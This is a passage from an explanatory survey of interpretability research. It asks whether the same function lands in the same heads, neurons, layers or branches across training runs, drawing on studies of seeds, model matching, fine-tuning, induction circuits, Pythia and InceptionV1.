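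Singh tested this on small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. Only the product of an attention head's query and key matrices affects where it attends, so rotating both matrices together doesn't change the model's output. Singh trained pairs of models that differed only by such rotations, on the same data in the same order. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as much as a control pair in which one model had a tiny random change to its weights. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Under plain gradient descent, the rotated pairs diverged no more than the control pairs.

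Other experiments also find that Adam depends on the choice of axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the weight space. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) found that even a small rotation of the data can lead Adam to a different kind of solution.

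Adam could therefore make some directions in the residual stream more likely than others, for instance by lining features up with the axes. But Adam still works the same way if the axes are reordered or their signs are flipped, so even if every run put "plural" exactly on an axis, the seed would decide which axis and which sign. This fits McCann's finding that the residual streams of different Pythia-70m runs effectively differ by a random rotation.

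### Matching two models

Researchers use model matching to find which components correspond in two runs, which means searching for the relabelling or rotation that best lines up the two networks.

Ainsworth and colleagues give three ways to match neurons. One is to run both networks on the same inputs, record how strongly each neuron responds, and pair each layer's neurons across the two networks so that their responses are as similar as possible. Fast algorithms can find the best pairing.

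Another way is to compare the weights, which requires no data but is harder. A neuron has one incoming weight for each neuron in the previous layer, so we can't compare two neurons' weights until we have paired up the neurons in that layer. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best overall match is NP-hard, so they approximate it by holding every layer but one fixed, finding the best pairing for that layer, and cycling through the layers until the pairings stop changing. This takes seconds to minutes. The third way, which takes the most computation, uses training to search for a pairing that makes the combined network perform well.

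They then test the match by averaging the two networks' weights. If neuron 3 detects curves in both networks, the averaged neuron will probably detect curves too. If it detects curves in one and colours in the other, the average is unlikely to do either well. More precisely, they move in a straight line from the weights of network *A* to those of network *B* and measure how far the loss *L* rises above the average of its values at the two ends. The highest rise is the loss barrier:

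max over λ from 0 to 1 of *L*((1 − λ)*A* + λ*B*) − ½(*L*(*A*) + *L*(*B*))

Without matching, the barrier between independently trained networks is usually high. Matching reduced it to zero for simple networks that read handwritten digits and for wide versions of ResNet, a common image-recognition design, trained on small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. A barrier also remained between narrower networks.

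Matching transformers also requires rotations. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) matched independently trained six-layer models by reordering their heads and neurons and rotating their residual streams. For comparison, they tried reordering the numbers in the stream instead of rotating it.

| Matching | Barrier, image model | Barrier, language model |
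|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Reordering and rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Theus and colleagues first estimated the rotation by comparing weights. Its angles were spread almost evenly around the circle, as expected if the two runs' directions were independent. They then trained the match to reduce the combined model's loss, which changed the rotation slightly and left the pairings of heads and neurons essentially unchanged.

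A barrier near zero is good evidence that two runs found similar solutions under different labels. The low barrier doesn't come from changing what either model does, because every reordering and rotation leaves the model's outputs the same. The matching pairs neurons and heads only within the same layer, so a low barrier also suggests that the two runs do similar work in each layer. But a rotation of 512 dimensions has about 131,000 adjustable angles, and Theus and colleagues tuned them on the same kind of loss that the barrier measures. Two networks with no barrier between them can also give different answers on individual examples, so their circuits need not be identical.

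Ainsworth and colleagues note that failing to find a good match doesn't show that none exists, because there are far too many arrangements to check. They also constructed a case by hand in which no reordering of the neurons removes the barrier. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee a match, so the successes must come partly from training's tendency to find similar solutions.

### How heads that start alike come to differ

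If all the heads in a layer started with the same weights, they would receive the same updates and stay identical throughout training. Random starting weights make them slightly different, and training amplifies the differences.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) works this out for a single attention layer. Each input is a sequence of tokens, where one token contains a signal and the rest are noise. The layer has to pick out the token with the signal, and it averages its heads' outputs. In one version of the task, the signal has two parts, one that is the same in every sequence and one whose sign is random.

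At first, all the heads learn to detect the constant part. Only differences in their starting weights or random variation in the training data can make them split up. Some then learn to detect the plus version of the other part, and others the minus version.

A simplified calculation with two heads shows why small differences matter. Let δ be the difference between how strongly the two heads favour the plus version. Near the tie, δ grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so after training for time *t* it is

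δ(*t*) = δ(0)*e*^(*ct*)

where *c* is a positive constant. If δ(0) is exactly zero, the heads never separate. If it is slightly positive, the first head ends up with the plus version, and if it is slightly negative, the second head does. Two seeds with almost the same starting weights can therefore give opposite assignments.

This also explains why the split comes late. When tokens have *D* dimensions, the starting differences are roughly 1/√*D* in size, so they take time proportional to log *D* to become noticeable. In a simulation with two heads and 10,000 dimensions, the heads began to learn the constant part at about time 1 and separated at about time 10. The exact time of separation varied between runs because it depends on the starting weights.

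When a signal has several varying parts, the heads learn the strongest first. Which side each head ends up on depends on the starting weights, but the number of heads on each side is more predictable. In a simulation with eight heads, too many initially went to one side, and some later moved across until the split was even. In this model, the task largely determines which roles the layer fills, and the seed determines which head fills each role.

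The model leaves out much of a real transformer, including the residual stream and any interaction between layers. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated the complexity of each head in a two-layer transformer at many points during its training on ordinary text and code. They did this by measuring how much the loss rises when the head's weights change slightly. The heads' complexity curves were similar at first and then diverged. By the end, the curves fell into groups that matched what the heads did, such as attending to the previous token, performing induction, or recalling common sequences of tokens.

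Heads can also change function during training. The heads that became previous-token and induction heads had earlier helped predict simple, common sequences. The model's two induction heads ended up with nearly the same complexity, but one was more important for predicting code. The complexity estimates may not be accurate in absolute terms, though Wang and colleagues have reason to trust how they rank the heads. They also checked the main groups of heads by other methods, such as ablation. Their results fit the theory's account of heads starting out alike and separating during training, but don't show that the starting weights decided which function each head took on.

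### Copies that share their starting weights

If starting weights break the tie, we might expect two runs with the same starting weights to put their functions in the same places. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained an image-recognition network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the images ordered and altered differently. They then looked for a barrier between the copies without relabelling any neurons.

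When the copies split before any training, only the smallest network had almost no barrier. For the others, moving from one copy to the other raised the error to the level of random guessing. The barrier disappeared when the copies split later, after 3% of training for ResNet-20, 1.5% for VGG-16, 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the researchers also gave the copies a full-length training schedule after the split, and the results were the same. So the barrier didn't disappear just because the later copies had less time to drift apart.

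This means copies that split after the early phase probably keep the same functions in the same numbered neurons, since averaging their weights would otherwise cause damage. It also means the starting weights alone don't determine where functions end up, and that the order of the data early in training matters too.

Two runs with the same starting weights and data order can still end up in different places if anything else differs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks with the same settings and random choices, but changed one network's weights once. Changing a single weight at the start reliably produced a barrier between the finished networks. The same change had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights, produced a barrier. Training was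 more stable with wider, shallower networks and with a step size that increased more slowly at the start, but even using both together didn't remove the barrier for changes made at the start.

One explanation is that the two networks find the same solution but assign it to different neurons. Kwok and colleagues tested this by matching the neurons, but this didn't lower the barrier. They conclude that the networks probably differ in function. That result alone is only suggestive, because matching also fails to remove the barrier between ordinary-width ResNets with different starting weights, so the method may be missing a match that exists. But matching usually at least lowers the barrier for networks with different starting weights, and here it had no effect, which is stronger evidence for their conclusion.

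A barrier shows that two networks' weights don't average well, but not that each function has moved to a different neuron. Two networks with the same starting weights might still have the same function in the same-numbered head more often than chance, since they start with the same small differences between heads. Testing this would mean locating particular circuits in both networks, which neither Frankle and colleagues nor Kwok and colleagues did.

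The seed can also decide whether a network learns an ability at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did badly, though larger models were more likely to succeed. Relabelling heads or neurons can't explain this split, because it doesn't change a network's answers. We can only compare which heads contain a general method for addition across runs that learned one.

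### Fine-tuned descendants of one model

Most models that people use aren't independent runs in this sense. A developer trains a base model from random weights, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. All models fine-tuned from the same base start with heads that have already specialized in the same way, so the same functions are likely to stay in the same heads.

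The best direct evidence comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, in which Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Meta's language model Llama-7B keeps track of objects. They typically listed the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and then asked what one of them contained. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task. When they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average value, Llama-7B was as accurate as before.

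They then tested the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B, without adjusting the circuit. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on arithmetic.

| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

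Random sets of heads of the same size had an accuracy of about zero. In independent runs, keeping the same numbered heads would be little better than choosing at random within each layer, so this is strong evidence that the circuit stayed in place during fine-tuning. The circuit also grew, because when Prakash and colleagues searched for it again in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads in each, including most of the original ones. The base model's circuit therefore contained the core of the mechanism but lacked many heads that the fine-tuned models also used.

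The directions also seem to have survived fine-tuning. When the researchers copied the activations of the circuit's heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, without relabeling or rotating anything, Llama-7B became better at the task. This would be very unlikely to work between independent runs, whose residual streams differ by an arbitrary rotation.

Prakash and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Jain and colleagues, who used specially constructed transformers and found that fine-tuning rarely alters existing abilities. Singh's experiments are consistent with this. In one, two models that differed only by a rotation were trained separately with Adam. Averaging the trained models raised the loss slightly, even after realignment. Averaging did not raise the loss for copies that shared a short period of training, or for copies fine-tuned from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language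 model.

Fine-tuned copies don't always stay this close. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were generally far more stable than networks with random weights, but they also describe work by Juneja and colleagues that found barriers between language models fine-tuned from the same base. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT from three points in its pre-training, the most heavily trained version had the largest barriers on two of five tasks. Longer pre-training also reduced stability in some tests with OLMo, a more recent language model. None of these experiments tested whether circuits had moved.

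Sharing most of their starting weights doesn't always make runs turn out alike either. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, and used 80 different seeds to give new random weights to its last attention layer and to the part that turns the final vector into word probabilities. They then continued training each version on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the versions split into two groups. One scored close to zero because it hadn't learned to give answers in the right format, while the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All 80 versions started with the same weights in every earlier layer, so the new random weights were enough to determine which group a version joined. When questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, every version learned the format, as did the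 larger Qwen2.5-1.5B with only 10%.

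## How the order of computation ties a function to a depth

Heads in different layers aren't interchangeable, because a head can read only what earlier layers have written. If a function takes two steps, and the second needs the result of the first, the second has to happen in a later layer.

### The induction circuit on five tokens

The induction circuit is the best-understood example. Suppose a model has to predict the next token after "blue fox ran and blue". "Fox" is a reasonable guess because it followed "blue" the first time. To make this guess, the model uses a previous-token head and then an induction head.

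At every position, the previous-token head writes the identity of the token just before into the residual stream:

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | nothing useful |
| 2 | fox | "the token before this is *blue*" |
| 3 | ran | "the token before this is *fox*" |
| 4 | and | "the token before this is *ran*" |
| 5 | blue | "the token before this is *and*" |

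At position 5, the induction head then computes a vector called a query from the current token, "blue", and compares it with a vector called a key at each position. The keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is position 2, where the stream records that the previous token was "blue". The induction head attends to position 2 and copies "fox", making it more probable as the next token.

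Without the first step, the stream at position 2 would contain "fox" but no information about "blue". The only earlier match for "blue" would be position 1, and copying from there would wrongly give "blue" again.

All the heads in a layer read the stream as it stood before any of them wrote to it. If the two heads were in the same layer, the previous-token head's output would arrive too late for the induction head to use. A one-layer transformer therefore can't run this circuit, and the induction head can't be in layer 1 of any transformer.

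The previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head, but this is a weak constraint in a deep model. With *L* layers, the two heads can occupy *L*(*L* − 1)/2 different pairs of layers, which is 15 for a model with six layers and 276 for a model with 24.

Longer chains have less freedom. Suppose a function takes *k* steps, each of which needs a head that reads the result of the step before. Step *j* can't come before layer *j*, because *j* − 1 steps have to come first. It also can't come after layer *L* − *k* + *j*, because the remaining steps need layers too. So each step has

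*L* − *k* + 1

possible layers. In a six-layer model, each step of a two-step chain has five possible layers, while each step of a six-step chain has only one. The order of computation therefore fixes a function's layer only when the chain is about as long as the network is deep.

### How much slack the residual stream leaves

The two heads of an induction circuit can be in layers that are far apart because what a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A layer that reads *x* and computes *f*(*x*) passes on *x* + *f*(*x*).

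We can use the same sum to work out when two layers could change places. Suppose a layer that computes *f* comes just before a layer that computes *g*. The result in this order, and the result after swapping them, are:

*x* + *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x* + *f*(*x*))

*x* + *g*(*x*) + *f*(*x* + *g*(*x*))

If neither layer's output depends on what the other writes, both orders give *x* + *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*), so swapping the layers changes nothing. If *g* depends on the output of *f*, the swap damages the result.

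Suppose the previous-token head is in layer 2 and the induction head is in layer 5. Swapping layers 3 and 4, or skipping either one, would leave the circuit working as long as it didn't disturb the inputs the two heads use. Swapping layers 2 and 5, or skipping layer 2, would break the circuit. But a real model runs many circuits at once, so a swap that is harmless to one may break another.

An ablation experiment on the 24-layer model Pythia-410M gives some evidence that trained models have slack. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott picked six heads, all in the first six layers, that attended strongly from ambiguous words to disambiguating ones. They set to zero the weights that direct these heads' attention. At each layer, they then compared the model's vectors for ambiguous words with people's judgements of how closely two uses of a word were related.

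The damage was clearest in the first 12 layers. By the last layers, it was no greater than from ablating six other heads in the same layers. Later layers had apparently got the information by another route. This route may have taken time to form, because the same ablation did affect the last layers at about step 1,000 of training.

The evidence is weak because the ablation had only a small effect on average and removing heads is milder than removing a whole layer. Rivière and Trott think heads in the larger model, Pythia-410M, may overlap in function. It has 384 heads, while Pythia-14M has 24, and ablating the corresponding heads in Pythia-14M did about 30 times as much damage.

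### When and where previous-token heads form

In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the previous-token head of an induction circuit could be in any of the first five. Trott looked at where such heads form in four sizes of Pythia (14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), using nine seeds for each size.

The models read ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a head *h* and a sentence of *n* tokens, Trott calculated

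*R*ₕ = (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1), summed from *i* = 2 to *n*

where *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of token *i*'s attention that goes to the token before it. The sum skips the first token, which has nothing before it. A head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1.

Trott scored every head at 16 points in training and recorded the highest score in each model at each point. In all four sizes, this score began to climb at about step 1,000, when the models had read roughly 2 billion of their 300 billion tokens. The curves of this score over training correlated at 0.99 on average between models of the same size with different seeds, and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models the score rose slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and reached a higher peak.

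These correlations reflect only timing, because each curve follows the highest score in the whole model and would look the same whether the head was in layer 1 or layer 5. Any two curves that start flat and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, so the shared onset is more informative than the correlation of 0.99.

Position was much less consistent across seeds than timing. In Pythia-14M, the previous-token heads tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4. Agreement between models of different sizes was low, though there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers. On average, heads in later layers attended less to the previous token. Trott concludes that these heads are systematic "in when but not where they appear".

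Two features of the study limit what we can conclude about position. First, Trott measured attention, not causal role, so some of the heads may not belong to induction circuits. Second, the results for position changed when Trott scored heads by the ratio of their attention to the previous token to their attention to the current one, while the results for timing stayed essentially the same. Some of the disagreement about position may therefore come from how Trott defined the heads.

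### Layer 3 or layer 4

Rivière and Trott found a similar split across the same nine seeds of Pythia-14M when they looked for the head that attends most to disambiguating words. In roughly half of the finished models this head was in layer 3, and in the other half it was in layer 4. In both groups, attention to the disambiguating word changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.

If the head's layer were random in each run, the chance that all nine runs would place it within the same two of the six layers would be about one in 1,300. So something narrows the head's depth to two neighbouring layers, and the seed then determines which of the two it forms in. The order of computation can't be the whole explanation, at least for a head that only has to find the previous token, because such a head doesn't need another head to act first and could in principle form in layer 1.

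The two studies may have picked out some of the same heads, so their findings may not be independent. In the test sentences, the disambiguating word always came directly before the ambiguous one, as in "marinated lamb", so an ordinary previous-token head would score highly on both measures. One of the two heads that stood out in the main run of Pythia-14M, head 2 of layer 3, seems to be close to a previous-token head. When the researchers changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of", while head 1 of the same layer still attended to "friendly".

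The layer also depends on the kind of disambiguation. When a verb settled the meaning, as in "He swung the bat", the heads that attended to the verb were mostly in layer 6. The split between layers 3 and 4 applies to descriptive words directly before a noun, and we shouldn't expect it to hold for disambiguation in general.

Heads can also take over from one another during training. In the main run, ablating head 1 of layer 3 did more harm early in training, and ablating head 2 of the same layer did more harm later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". The function's main head changed, but its layer did not. Comparing two runs at different stages of training could make a handover that happens in both look like a difference between them.

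### How often two runs agree

To see how much it helps to know that a head is in one of two layers, suppose a function always has one main head, equally likely to be in layer 3 or layer 4. Each layer has four interchangeable heads, so each head within a layer is equally likely to be the main one.

Two runs both use layer 3 with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, and both use layer 4 with the same probability, so they use the same layer half the time. When they do, they use the same head one time in four, so the probability that they match on both layer and head is ½ × ¼ = ⅛.

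| Where the main head can be | Chance of the same layer | Chance of the same head |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 24 heads | 1 in 6 | 1 in 24 |
| Two layers, evenly split | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
| Always the same layer | certain | 1 in 4 |

The two-layer pattern makes agreement between runs on the exact head three times as likely as it would be if all 24 heads were equally likely, entirely because it narrows down the layer.

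Nine runs can't split evenly between two layers. If five used layer 3 and four used layer 4, then 10 + 6 = 16 of the 36 possible pairs of runs would share a layer. A researcher who compared every pair would see 44% of them match, even though the underlying chance that two runs share a layer could well be one half.

More generally, if the head is in layer *l* with probability *p*ₗ and each layer has *H* heads, two runs agree on the layer with probability Σ*p*ₗ² and on the head with probability Σ*p*ₗ²/*H*. The probability of agreeing on the head can't exceed 1/*H*, which is 1 in 16 for Pythia-410M.

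Someone who has found a head in one seed of Pythia-14M should expect to check about eight heads to find its counterpart in another seed. Checking only the same-numbered head would usually fail, and checking only the same layer would fail half the time. Matching heads across all layers would avoid both problems.

### Relative depth across model families

Because layers compute in order, we can expect a function to need a minimum number of layers, but not to appear at the same relative depth in every model. An induction circuit could be complete by layer 2 in a model with six layers or 96. If circuits do keep the same relative depth as models get deeper, training must be spreading the work over the available layers instead of finishing each function as early as possible.

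The heads that attend to disambiguating words don't show this in Pythia. In the main run of Pythia-14M, the two heads that stood out were in layer 3 of six, a relative depth of 0.5. The six heads that Rivière and Trott ablated in Pythia-410M were in layers 1 to 6 of 24, relative depths of 0.04 to 0.25. The heads in the two models are closer in layer number than in relative depth. But this compares only one run of each size, and the researchers used more demanding tests to choose the heads in the larger model.

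Two other studies looked for larger functional groups in models from different developers. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words to language models with up to 13 billion weights, and selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences compared with the made-up words. Across all their experiments, they analysed 18 models from families including GPT-2, Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

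Ablating these language units in ten of the models made all ten much worse at language tasks. Mistral-7B's score on a grammar test fell from 80% to 33%, but ablating the same number of random units lowered it only to 79%. So each of the ten models had a small group of units that it needed for language.

The same approach worked less well for other abilities. The researchers looked for reasoning units with hard and easy arithmetic, and for units involved in understanding other people's minds with stories about false beliefs. Ablating the reasoning units had the expected effect in only three of ten models, and ablating the social units in four. For these abilities, the method often found no clear functional group whose depth we could compare.

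AlKhamissi and colleagues plotted each layer's selectivity for language against its relative depth in all 18 models, but didn't measure how closely the models agreed. They note that the language and arithmetic units clustered in particular layers, while the social units were more spread out, possibly because the test for them used only ten stories of each kind. The language units were also distributed similarly before and after models were fine-tuned to follow instructions, which fits the earlier evidence that circuits stay in place during fine-tuning.

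These results are also hard to read a depth from because each unit is one of the numbers in the residual stream after a particular layer, and the stream carries its contents forward. If a number differs between sentences and made-up words after layer 10, it will probably still differ after layer 11, even if layer 11 contributed nothing. The distribution of units therefore shows where the difference is present, which may be well after the layer that produced it.

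*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying neurons, each of which belongs to a single layer. It compared six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion weights and 40 to 88 layers, on 46 tasks that tested language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning or social reasoning.

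Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differed slightly but needed different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" needs "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". The researchers gave each neuron the score

(*z*₁ − *z*₂) × *g*

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the neuron's values for the two prompts, and *g* is how much the model's preference for the right answer would change with a small change in the neuron's value. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the prompts and also affects the answer. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

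They then measured the overlap between these sets by dividing the number of neurons that two tasks shared by the number that either task used. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks of the same type and 3.0% for tasks of different types. If each task has 2,000 neurons, two tasks of the same type share about 460 and two of different types share about 120. Two random sets of 2,000, drawn from 2 million neurons, would share about two.

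Ablation showed the same pattern. Interfering with one task's neurons reduced accuracy on other tasks of the same type by an average of 25.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points on tasks of different types. This held in all six models, though the effect was weaker for social reasoning.

The groups seem to depend on whether a model can do the tasks. As a control, the researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which did well on language but far below chance on reasoning. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. So a weak model may have no group at any depth to compare with a strong model's.

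The six models also agreed on which tasks share neurons, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between pairs of models. This doesn't show that they agreed on location, because two models could have the same pattern of sharing even if one did its arithmetic in the first half of the network and the other in the second.

The depth results are averaged over the six models, with each model's layers rescaled to run from 0 to 100%. Neurons for all four types of task were concentrated in the middle-to-late layers, and language neurons were also common in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that early layers extract the meaning of the text and later layers carry out the reasoning. This is plausible, but an average can't show that the models match. If the neurons for one type of task peaked at 50% depth in three models and at 80% in the other three, the average could still show a broad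 concentration in the middle-to-late layers.

The method also favours later layers, because Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt. They would miss neurons that process earlier parts of the prompt, and early layers may do much of this work. In the induction circuit, for example, the previous-token head does its useful work on "blue fox ran and blue" at position 2, while the induction head acts at position 5. Looking only at the last token would find the induction head but miss the previous-token head.

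We also can't combine the two studies to get a depth for language, because they seem to have found different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that ablating their language units left models unable to understand a question, and therefore to do any task posed in words. When Han and colleagues ablated their language neurons, accuracy on other types of task fell by less than half a percentage point. AlKhamissi's units probably include much of what a model needs to read its input, while Han's neurons are specific to matters such as choosing "are" over "is".

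Han and colleagues found that formal, physical and social reasoning were concentrated in the same layers but used largely different neurons. Depth would therefore do little to distinguish these kinds of reasoning, even if every model had the average profile the study found. A researcher moving to a new model would know roughly which layers to search for reasoning neurons, but would still have to run the tasks to learn which neurons served each kind.

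## Architectures that give functions a fixed place

In a standard transformer, the order of computation narrows down how deep in the network a function sits, but the design doesn't favour any head or neuron over others in the same layer. Other designs distinguish parts of a layer by splitting it into separate branches or giving its neurons positions on a map. Developers can also remove a network's symmetries or choose which weights learn from which data.

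### AlexNet's two halves

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet, an image-recognition network that was too big for the memory of one graphics processor. So Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton put half of each convolutional layer on each of two processors. A neuron in these layers applies a small filter across the image. The first layer has 96 filters, 48 on each processor, and second-layer neurons read only from the 48 on their own processor. The two halves first exchange information at the third layer.

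After training, the first-layer filters on one GPU mostly ignored colour and detected edges and fine patterns, while those on the other mostly responded to colour. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that this split appeared in every run, whatever the starting weights, though which GPU handled colour could vary.

Symmetry explains both parts of this result. The processors hold identical designs, so swapping everything on one with everything on the other leaves the outputs unchanged, and each is equally likely to get the colour filters. Swapping a single colour filter with a single edge filter does change the outputs, because the second-layer neurons that used each filter no longer receive its output.

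The split therefore doesn't make the location of any one filter more predictable. Two runs put a given colour filter in the same half of the layer about half the time, both in AlexNet and in an ordinary layer of 96 filters. But in each AlexNet run the colour filters are grouped in one half, so someone who finds one of them knows which 48 filters to search for the others. In an ordinary layer, finding one would give almost no information about where the others are.

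Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) named this phenomenon in *Branch Specialization*. They report that the same division appears when AlexNet is retrained, when the first few layers of other designs are split in two, and when the training images come from Places, a dataset of scene photographs. They don't say how many runs they compared.

### Why branches specialise

Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop drives the split. If one branch starts with slightly better colour filters in its first layer, its second layer can build colour features more easily, which makes further colour filters in the first layer more useful. They offer this as an intuition and didn't test it by intervening in training.

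"Branch Specialization" tested whether the grouping exists without branches. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, are not split into branches. The paper applied singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers, to find the main patterns in which neurons connect strongly to which. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to separate coarse detail from fine. Both patterns also appeared in a version trained on the Places dataset.

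This suggested that a layer with more than two branches would divide by fineness of detail as well as colour. They built a small network with four branches, in which one branch specialised in fine black-and-white patterns, one in medium and mostly black-and-white patterns, one in medium colour patterns, and one in coarse colour patterns. This result comes from only one network, but it supports the idea that the training images largely determine which features belong together, and that the branches give each group a place to form.

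Competition between branches probably helps too. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, studied networks whose output *f* is the sum of the outputs *v*₁, *v*₂, … of identical branches that differ only in their starting weights. A layer's attention heads combine in the same way. For a weight *w* in branch *k*, the gradient of the loss *L* is

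∂*L*/∂*w* = (∂*v*ₖ/∂*w*) × (∂*L*/∂*f*)

The second factor is the same for every branch, and it shrinks to zero when the network as a whole gets an example right. So once one branch handles a certain kind of image, the others get little training signal to learn it.

In one experiment, 16 small branches learned to classify photographs. Some specialised in particular classes, while others contributed almost nothing. Branch 10 gave its most confident predictions for close-ups of horses, deer and large birds, and branch 14 for pictures of whole animals. In a toy problem, adding more branches hardly changed how many were active. Only the starting weights distinguish the branches, so branch 10 could just as easily be inactive in another run.

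### Branches that differ from one another

Giving a network's branches different architectures can make each function land in the same branch across training runs. *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, a 2021 workshop submission, tested this with a network that had to report the angle and average colour of striped patches. One branch was convolutional, which should suit finding edges. In the other, every neuron could read the whole image, which should suit averaging. The paper reports that the convolutional branch handled angle and the other branch handled colour in all ten seeds.

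The division was complete. The network's average squared error on angles was 0.0074 whether or not the colour branch was working. With only the colour branch working, the error was 0.3367, the same as with both branches disabled. Changing how much each task counted towards the loss didn't change which branch learned which task. If the assignment had depended only on the seed, with either outcome equally likely, the chance of all ten runs matching the prediction would have been 1 in 1,024.

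When the same experiment used two identical convolutional branches to report angle and size, the branches also specialised in five seeds, though both sometimes contributed to the angle task. The researchers had to label the branches by their function after training, because the left and right branches did not consistently take the same roles across runs.

We can estimate how large a difference between branches has to be by extending the earlier calculation for two heads. Let δ again be the difference between how strongly the two parts favour a function, and let the design add a constant push *b* towards the first part. Then δ changes at the rate *c*δ + *b*, which gives

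δ(*t*) = (δ(0) + *b*/*c*)*e*^(*ct*) − *b*/*c*

The first part wins if δ(0) + *b*/*c* is positive. With no push, the outcome depends on the seed, and each part wins in half of runs, as in AlexNet. If δ(0) follows a bell curve around zero across seeds and *b*/*c* equals one standard deviation of that curve, the first part wins in about 84% of runs. At two standard deviations, it wins in about 98%. A modest bias in the design can therefore make placement nearly certain, as long as it outweighs the small differences between starting weights.

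### What InceptionV1 shows

InceptionV1's later layers each have four branches, which differ by design in filter size. In layer mixed3a, Voss and colleagues found nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white. All nine were in the branch with 5×5 filters, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In the next layer, mixed3b, all 30 neurons for curves and related shapes were in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of that layer's 480 neurons.

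If each detector were equally likely to be in any neuron, the chances of this would be about

(32/256)⁹ ≈ 1 in 134 million

(96/480)³⁰ ≈ 1 in 9 × 10²⁰

The exact chances are even smaller, because two detectors can't occupy the same neuron. The researchers picked these groups after looking at the network, which makes the result less surprising than if they had picked them beforehand, but chance would still be an implausible explanation even with thousands of possible groupings.

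The calculation rules out random scatter within one trained network, but it doesn't show whether curves would land in the same branch in a second run. Voss and colleagues say that branches specialising in curves seem quite common, though they call this anecdotal and have carefully studied only the one in mixed3b. The InceptionV1 counts come from a single model, unlike the AlexNet claim, which is based on retraining.

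Filter size could also explain the counts, since a 5×5 filter covers more of the image than a 3×3 or 1×1 filter and may suit curves better. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b contain similar features at the same scale, yet the 5×5 branch has colour detectors in one and curves in the other. If filter size were the whole explanation, we would expect both 5×5 branches to contain both kinds. This is a fair reply, but it makes consistency across runs harder to predict, because if filter size doesn't determine which features a 5×5 branch gets, a retrained InceptionV1 might well have different features there.

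*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the search to five deeper layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. Single neurons in these layers often respond to several unrelated things, so Bozoukov first separated each layer's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that describes each activation with a few features out of many. In mixed4a, the 5×5 branch specialised in complex shapes. In the next four layers, the 5×5 branch mostly held animal features, progressing from animals in particular poses and positions to particular dog breeds. Colour features gathered in a 1×1 branch of mixed4d.

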